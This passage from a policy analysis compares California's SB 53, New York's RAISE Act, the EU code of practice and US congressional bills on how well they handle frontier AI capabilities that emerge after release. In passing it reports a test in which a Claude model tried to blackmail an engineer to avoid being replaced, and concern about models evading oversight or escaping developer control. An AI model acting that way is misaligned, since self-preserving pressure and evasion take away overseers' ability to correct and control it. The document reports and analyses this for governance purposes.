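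### The reasons written into the laws

The committee's July analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning about "sudden leaps in AI capabilities" to answer critics who thought the evidence too thin to justify regulation. The warning is a reason to act early, and it would support a ban at least as well as a disclosure rule.

Elsewhere the committee relied on something closer to the original surprise argument. It attributed progress in AI mostly to "scaling", and cited a projection that some models in 2030 might be trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as models in 2023. It also warned that compute might become a poorer guide to risk, partly because more efficient training could let developers build dangerous models with less compute. That is a real problem, but it doesn't concern changes to a model after testing.

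One of the legislative findings in SB 53 is that incident reports will help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. This is the closest the law comes to justifying a duty by the possibility of surprise. But the reporting duty fits this finding poorly, because three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already occurred. A developer that noticed a new capability before it caused harm would usually have nothing to report.

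New York's findings give the same reason for incident reports, but they are weak evidence of what New York's legislators thought because the amended RAISE Act copied so much of California's text.

Concern about surprising behaviour probably did influence one part of SB 53. Its rules on internal use require developers to consider whether a model might get around human oversight, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) links these rules to growing concern about AI systems evading controls. The committee had described several such cases, including a test in which a Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. These cases concern how a model behaves, and they could arise without any gain in capability after testing.

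The EU code fits the revised argument far better. Its recitals, which state its purpose, say that companies should update their risk management as existing capabilities improve and new ones emerge, and should consider the software that might surround a model and the computing power available when it runs. Measure 7.6, on updating the Model Report, puts this into practice.

The older American bills also fit the argument better than the laws that replaced them. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required developers to consider how later modifications and added software might change a model. If the revised argument had persuaded legislators to drop the bans, they should have wanted to keep those clauses most of all, but both states replaced them with a requirement that developers describe their own methods.

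### An argument from reasoning models to a form of law

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, did draw a conclusion about the form of regulation from how reasoning models work. Laws like SB 1047 cover models based on their training compute, which makes sense if training compute largely determines what a model can do. But o1 performed better when it had longer to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and maths, although it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. Citing Davidson and colleagues, they added that a system's abilities also depend on its scaffolding.

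They also expected compute to become harder to count. Developers once spent about 1% of their training compute on post-training, and industry observers now put the share at 10 to 20%. A legislature could decide whether to also count compute used to generate training data or spent on failed training runs, but its decisions might soon be out of date.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore proposed regulating companies. A law might cover any company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It could require the company to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or deploying, including models used only by its own staff. Between these disclosures, the company would also have to report any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable. Officials would not have to decide whether better scaffolding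 had turned an old model into a new one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan thought AI companies were more like banks than drug makers, because the safety of an AI product depends on continuous monitoring and on the company's other systems. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory seldom makes that pill more dangerous. A bank's mistakes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

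This is a good argument against relying only on a single test before release, but not against licensing, since banks need licences too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted this. They listed possible duties ranging from disclosure to the operating licences and constant inspections of the nuclear industry, and did not choose between them. A legislator could agree with their whole analysis and still require a company to get permission before each major release.

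*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also links the design of regulation to the end of the period when developers improved models mainly by enlarging the initial training run. It argues that during that period, regulators could track the companies that were scaling up and roughly predict how much better the next model would be. This differs sharply from the original surprise argument, which treated larger training runs as the source of the unpredictability. If the newer account is right, regulators have less reason to look to training compute for warning of danger, but they still have to decide how to respond to a warning.

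Ball and Ramakrishnan's influence on SB 53 is hard to show. They published their paper on 7 July 2025, and the version of the bill dated 8 July already required companies to report on internal use at set intervals. The idea may have reached legislators earlier, since they thank Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the leaders of the California Report, for his comments. But the committee gave a different reason for adding a revenue test: to avoid overburdening start-ups. SB 53 also still requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, which keeps the problem of definition that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. The federal FRONTIER Act, which uses spending on AI development as well as revenue, is closer to their proposal.

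### Political and practical explanations

Industry opposition explains the changes in California better. In his veto message, Newsom noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) presented the decision as the defeat of a bill the industry disliked. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an account of the politics of SB 53 in September 2025, goes further, saying that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". That is a journalist's judgement of his motives, and Newsom never gave industry pressure as his reason.

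The evidence about the changes made in 2025 is firmer. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed amendments intended to address opponents' concerns. Besides narrowing the definitions of an incident, they limited the duty to write a safety framework to large developers and simplified what companies had to disclose. Transformer reported that legislators also removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The governor's own experts had supported audits.

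The July version of SB 53 had no ban either, so these amendments do not directly explain its absence. Wiener most likely left it out because he expected another veto. He needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had rejected his last bill, and California's experts had given him recommendations that Newsom could hardly dismiss. Transformer describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out those recommendations "without spooking industry critics". When Newsom signed it, he said that it protected communities while ensuring that the AI industry "continues to thrive", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*.

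A more charitable explanation, that there was too little evidence of harm to justify anything stronger, probably accounts for part of the appeal of SB 53 but does not fit the order of events. Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence for large-scale AI-enabled attacks and loss of control inconclusive, and noted that some experts thought such dangers were decades away while others thought they could arise within months. A cautious legislator might reasonably start with disclosure and consider a ban later. But the California Report said in June 2025 that evidence of several dangers had grown since its draft in March, and the amendments that weakened SB 53 came after that.

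A disclosure law was easier to pass because several developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards. Lawfare describes SB 53 as formalising what a few of them did. In the law's findings, the legislature mentions the voluntary frameworks and complains that not every company's reporting is consistent. These existing practices explain the form of the new duties well, but they don't explain why the ban was dropped, since SB 1047 had combined a ban with a written safety protocol of much the same kind.

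Companies also complained about having to follow different laws in different states. In August 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Congress had considered a moratorium on state AI laws earlier in the year, and Transformer treated that plan as dead for now. The threat of a federal override may have encouraged states to keep their laws modest, but Lehane's letter came after the ban had been removed from California's bill.

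### Separate answers for California, New York and the EU

The table sets out the most likely causes in each place.

| | What prompted regulation | What shaped particular clauses | What removed the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Fear of catastrophic harm, including from sudden leaps in capability | The California Report's case for disclosure; companies' existing frameworks; concern about models evading control | The veto, industry opposition and the need for Newsom's signature |
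| New York | Probably the same fear | At first, concern about later changes to models; after 2026, mostly California's text | The governor's objection to vague duties and the wish to match California |
| EU | Concern about large-scale risks from general-purpose models | The AI Act's own duties; probably the revised surprise argument | No ban to remove |

New York's amended Act shows that its wording came from California's SB 53. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and 81 days after he signed it Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it along similar lines. But the wish for matching laws cannot be the whole explanation, because New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added a registration scheme that California lacks. It was willing to differ on provisions it cared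 about enough, and the ban was evidently not one of them. Hochul's complaint that the original duties were not specific enough may help to explain this, since "unreasonable risk" is a much vaguer test than a deadline.

In the EU, the order of events limits how much the revised argument can have influenced the law. The AI Act dates from June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models cannot have caused its requirements that providers assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But the Act did allow for some surprises. Bommasani and colleagues describe how a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk even if it falls below every numerical threshold.

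The code's experts published their first draft later, in November 2024, and finished in July 2025, while every major developer was turning to reasoning models. They had to explain what continuous risk management meant in practice, and they named further post-training, new tools and changes in inference compute as developments that could require a new assessment. The revised argument was not the only possible source for these clauses, because published research had shown since 2023 how much a model could improve with additions that took little compute. But the code is the only one of the three sets of rules whose clauses are hard to explain without the revised argument.

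## Whether continuing duties answer the revised surprise argument

A law can address an argument even if that argument did little to get it passed. The revised surprise argument is that post-training, scaffolding and inference compute can make a model dangerous after it has passed its tests. Preventing harm then requires people to notice the new ability and restrict the model before anyone misuses it.

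### A hypothetical timeline

Suppose a large developer releases a model after tests find nothing alarming. The events in this table are invented and take place after New York's law has come into force.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer releases the model |
| 60 | An outsider publishes scaffolding that lets the model carry out a whole cyberattack by itself |
| 70 | A criminal sets it loose on a payments company, causing $1.2 billion of damage |
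| 80 | The developer discovers that its model carried out the attack |
| 83 | New York's 72-hour deadline for a report |
| 85 | The EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 95 | California's 15-day deadline |

A test on day 0 would have missed the ability, because the scaffolding did not exist yet. California officials might learn of the attack 25 days after it happened. They could still use the report to warn other likely targets, and other developers could check whether the scaffolding works on their own models. But a shorter deadline would not have helped the payments company, because even if California adopted New York's 72 hours, the report would arrive 13 days after the damage.

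Someone could have prevented the attack only between day 60 and day 70. Retesting on fixed dates helps if a test happens to fall within those ten days. If the ability could appear at any time, the chance depends on how often the developer tests:

every 90 days: 10 ÷ 90 = 11%

every 30 days: 10 ÷ 30 = 33%

every 10 days: 10 ÷ 10 = 100%

Even then, the testers would have to try the new scaffolding. Anderljung and colleagues suggested reassessment every three months, which would usually come too late for misuse this fast but would suit an ability that nobody exploits for a year.

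Monitoring has a better chance. A developer that searched software repositories and online forums, as the EU code suggests, might find the scaffolding on day 62 and block it the next day without official help. The law would matter if the developer did not want to look, or looked and did nothing.

### The case for following the model

A release test happens once, but the product keeps changing afterwards. In the timeline, a regulator with unlimited staff and a perfect test would still have approved the model. A duty to monitor and reassess applies on day 62 as well as on day 0, whether or not anyone predicted the ability. It should also work better with practice, because developers learn from each incident what to look for next.

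This is a good argument for the duties lawmakers could write, but it fits the European duties much better than the American ones. SB 53 would not have required the developer to do anything about the scaffolding between day 60 and day 80 unless the developer's own framework promised it. Stanford Law School concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rated the law no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles covering a system's whole life, though a disclosure law was bound to do badly on that scale.

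Even the EU code might have failed here. It gives a developer that learns of outside scaffolding a "reasonable amount of time" to update its assessment, and eight days might not be enough for a full one. The code would help mainly by making the developer more likely to be looking for such scaffolding.

The comparison with a release test also overstates the advantage of continuing duties. A licensing authority can revoke a licence, so it too could have intervened on day 62 if it had learned of the scaffolding. Its advantage over California's officials would be its power to act on what it learned.

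### Triggers and the power to stop a model

Some critics therefore think continuing duties are adequate only if a change in capability triggers them and an official can order a stop. In a letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026), a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Consumer Reports argued that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The business group Leadership Now Project also wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

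A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to report certain dangerous capabilities to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, even if nobody had yet been hurt, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If the developer found the scaffolding on day 62, its report would be due by day 69, one day before the attack. SB 53 would not require a report at that point.

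An official would then need the power to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk on day 62 would have until day 65 to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. That would leave five days for an emergency order.

The federal government has already shown that it can interrupt access to a model quickly. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to two of Anthropic's models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, links the Commerce Department's action to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The episode is a poor precedent for safety law, though, because export controls were designed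 to keep technology from foreigners. It also gives some idea of the disruption caused by interrupting access, since customers went without the models for 19 days whether or not they had done anything wrong.

The main objection to a power to stop an AI product is that it is hard to decide how much evidence officials should need. If they must prove that a disaster is close, they may wait too long, and if they need only a suspicion, a rumour may lead them to shut down a product that hospitals rely on. The danger is smaller if officials can order something narrower, such as blocking one kind of request.

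An order also works only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced in July, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend their systems, including by cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). California dropped a similar duty along with SB 1047. For models that stay on their developers' servers, a capability trigger combined with a power to stop seems to answer the revised argument better than a release test or current American laws.

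### Approval and irreversible harm

A system for learning from mistakes has little value if nobody can undo them. Supporters of approval before release also argue that companies cannot be trusted to stop themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if safeguards fell behind, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour those promises. OpenAI later decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts against that claim, though the company remains free to reverse the decision.

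A simple formula shows when approval would be worth the wait. Let p be the chance that a new model could cause a catastrophe, H the cost of that catastrophe, a the share of dangerous models that the approving authority would catch, and c the share that continuing duties would stop in time anyway. If the two checks work independently, the benefit of adding approval is:

p × H × a × (1 − c)

Suppose p is 1%, H is $100 billion and a is 50%. The value of c might be 80% for a model on the developer's own servers and zero for a model with published weights.

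Own servers: 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.5 × 0.2 = $100 million

Published weights: 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.5 × 1 = $500 million

Suppose approval takes 45 days and the model would add 10% to a company's $20 billion annual revenue. The delay costs the company about $247 million in revenue. On these made-up numbers, approval is worthwhile for published weights but not for the model the company can still control.

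But if the revised surprise argument is right, a is probably low, because an official testing the model on day 0 can't foresee the scaffolding of day 60 any better than the developer can. If a falls from 50% to 10%, the benefit for published weights falls to $100 million, and approval is no longer worth the delay even there. Approval is more valuable when harm is irreversible, but surprises after release make it less reliable. An authority could partly compensate by setting a wide safety margin and refusing models that came close to a dangerous level, and that margin would matter more than who ran the test.

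People who fear human extinction will object that H is too small. If H is large enough, approval passes the test for almost any other values, and the dispute is then over whether p is high enough to take seriously. This explains much of why some people want permits and others want reports.

### Lighter rules for gradual gains

If AI abilities improve gradually, the first misuse should be small and legislators will have time to respond. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for this reason, preferring rules based on demonstrated risks to approvals based on hypothetical ones. It expects incident reports to show lawmakers where stricter rules are needed. There are no agreed standards for dangerous AI behaviour, so an approval system might also enforce the wrong ones.

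But an ability can improve gradually while the harm arrives all at once. The arithmetic is the same as for GPT-3's three-digit sums. If a cyberattack has ten steps and the model's chance of success at each rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises far more:

0.80^10 = 11%

0.95^10 = 60%

The lighter approach also depends on officials hearing about the small failures that precede larger ones, and SB 53's definition of an incident excludes most of them. Lawmakers who wait for demonstrated risks therefore have good reason to want broader reporting than California requires.

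Reason Foundation itself sees two weaknesses in SB 53. It says that the computing power needed for a given level of performance often halves every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's threshold model with a quarter of the compute in 32 months:

10^26 ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10^25

The law would not cover the new model. Reason Foundation also fears that companies will treat the quarterly summaries of internal risk as a formality. If that happens, it expects legislators may turn to "heavier tools". California's first public summary of incidents will be an early chance to judge.

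### Four cases compared

The table separates what officials could catch before release from what would be caught later under the existing duties. A licence here means a revocable permit to release a model. New York's duties are close to California's in all four cases.

| Case | Licence | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger present at release but missed by weak elicitation | Caught before release if officials test better than the developer | Caught after release if monitoring or outside evaluators find it | Often caught only after serious harm |
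| Danger added later by scaffolding | Missed at release unless the safety margin covers it; officials can revoke the licence later | Caught when the developer learns of the scaffolding and reassesses the model | Often caught only after serious harm |
| Danger that appears in internal use | Missed until the company applies for release | May be caught by light tests during development | Summary of any assessment, normally within three months |
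| Danger in openly released weights | Caught before release if the danger is already detectable; no remedy afterwards | May be caught later, but nobody can recall the copies | May be reported later, but nobody can recall the copies |

A licence has its clearest advantage when the developer's tests were poor. Suppose the developer's tests and the officials' tests each miss 20% of dangerous abilities. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%:

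0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If officials use the same methods as the developer, they will make the same mistakes and the second test will add almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another, so an official who borrowed a developer's weaker harness would have repeated the developer's error. Officials need their own tools and enough time to use them. Independent evaluators can provide a similar check under the EU code, but they may not find the problem until customers already have the model.

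When scaffolding makes a model dangerous later, a licence depends on the same information as a continuing duty, because somebody has to tell the authority what happened on day 60. The licence could include conditions, such as a ban on connecting the model to certain tools. These would help with products the developer sells, but they would be harder to enforce against an outsider who builds software around an ordinary subscription.

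Licensing has a bigger gap when companies use models internally. A permit to release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally. ARI therefore asks in its letter for models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment. A permit to train or develop would cover these models, but it would have to specify how the company contains and monitors them, because nobody can test a model before it exists. California's quarterly summary is much too slow for an agent that can break into another company within hours, and is better suited to revealing a pattern of weak controls.

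The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for models with openly released weights, as long as tests can detect the danger by then. If an outsider's scaffolding makes published weights dangerous a year later, neither a licence nor a continuing duty can recall them. Regulators could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working. A warning might still give defenders time to fix software or screen orders for dangerous materials. For more protection, a legislature would have to require a larger safety margin before publication and accept that this would sometimes block harmless models.

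### Proposals before Congress

Several proposals in Congress would give officials a larger role before a model's release. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and provide for 45 days of access to a model before its release.

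On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. A single objection blocks unanimous consent, so this is little evidence of how a vote would have gone. Warner said he would keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

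Warner's earlier bill shows how such access could work. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to give the National Security Agency a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency would offer security advice, which the developer could ignore. A developer that withheld access could be fined at least $100,000 a day, and to remedy the violation it would have to withdraw the model and hand it over. A developer that gave access on time could still release the model on day 21, whatever the agency had found.

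That bill mainly answers the original argument, since it schedules one examination before release. It takes some account of later changes by covering any model that "could be modified" to do dangerous things well, which would give testers reason to try new tools and fine-tuning. It also sets no end date for the agency's access, so the agency could perhaps retest the weights with the scaffolding of day 60. But the bill doesn't require this, and the agency could still only give advice.

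Cruz was also negotiating a stronger bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. By mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have.

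The power to block a release would come closer to a licence than anything in SB 1047. Whether it answers the revised argument depends on details the senators had not settled. If the power ended on release day, it would have been useless in the timeline, but a continuing duty of care might have given the developer a reason to act on day 62. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported at the end of September that the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, and none seems to have taken place by early December.

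Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed by far the most demanding bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process ready. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

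The House version, H.R. 10538, would require permits to work on advanced AI and give the department complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department could change its definition of "advanced" as the technology improved.

This bill answers both arguments, at least on paper. Permits and access during development would deal with internal use, and Casar said that the bill targets AI systems that build better versions of themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The ban also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to become superintelligent. This wording addresses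 the revised argument, but it is hard to apply, because it is impossible to say with confidence which systems it covers if nobody can predict what scaffolding will add.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and in November Wilkins thought it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it.

Some proposals fall between these. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the licensing framework of 2023, introduced the bill on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's penalty for failing to register. But companies would only have to cooperate with the evaluation, not pass it, before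 deploying a system.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would combine independent audits before release with continuous testing by government and outside experts, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This combination fits the revised argument well. The framework is only an outline, but Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and could lead the committee from January.

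Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Because the power covers use as well as release, it could apply on day 62, if Commerce could persuade a judge in time. The draft would also prevent other agencies from suspending a model. If the draft's limits extended to export controls, Commerce could not repeat its June action without going to court first.

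| Proposal | Power before release | Argument it answers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act | 45 days of access | Mainly the original | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Block an unsafe model | The original; unclear on the revised | Talks stalled in September |
| Sanders and Casar's H.R. 10538 | Refuse permits for development and deployment | Both | Introduced, not passed |
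| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | Require participation in evaluation | Mainly the original | Introduced, not passed |
| Cantwell's framework | Require audits against federal standards | Both | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask a judge to stop a model | Parts of both | Privately circulated |

Like the FRONTIER Act, the bills will lapse in January. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, four fewer than the 60 normally needed to overcome a filibuster.

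### Cost, delay and expertise

The amount of work depends on what needs approval. A bill from 2024 would have created a review office with 50 technical experts, according to Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. Suppose eight developers each release six major models a year and each review takes 45 days. The average number of reviews in progress would be:

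8 × 6 × 45 ÷ 365 = 5.9

The office could assign about eight experts to each model review, which sounds manageable. But the revised argument implies that officials should also review important new tools and large increases in inference compute. If each developer made 20 such changes a year, about 20 reviews would be in progress at any time, with two or three experts on each. The office could therefore staff a licensing system for models, but it might not have enough experts to license every improvement.

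Money could ease the shortage. The House draft of June 2026 would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That would have paid for 200 specialists at $500,000 a year each, but left nothing for the computing power they would need. Continuing duties also require experts, because someone has to judge the developers' reports.

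Delay can also reduce safety. An update that fixes a dangerous flaw is a change to the model, but a company should not have to wait 45 days to release it. A licensing law would need an exception for urgent fixes, and officials would need to watch for companies that add new abilities to an update and call it a fix. Approval would also do less good if a foreign developer had already published the weights of a comparable model. Sanders and Casar would have the United States pursue international agreements, but these could take years.

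Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* objects to top-down mandates in general. It approves of Cantwell's reliance on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which usually issues voluntary guidance and revises it often. Flexible guidance suits a technology that keeps changing. However, Cantwell wants auditors to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before release, so her standards would probably have to be binding.

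A regulator could avoid much of the delay by approving a range of conditions. The permit might let a developer add tools and inference compute as long as the model stayed below a stated score on weekly tests run by the developer. If the model reached that score, the developer would have to restrict it and apply again. Officials would not have to review most changes, and a dangerous gain would lead to restrictions before the next scheduled review. The arrangement would still fail if the weekly tests used old scaffolding, so officials would need the right to choose new tests without warning.
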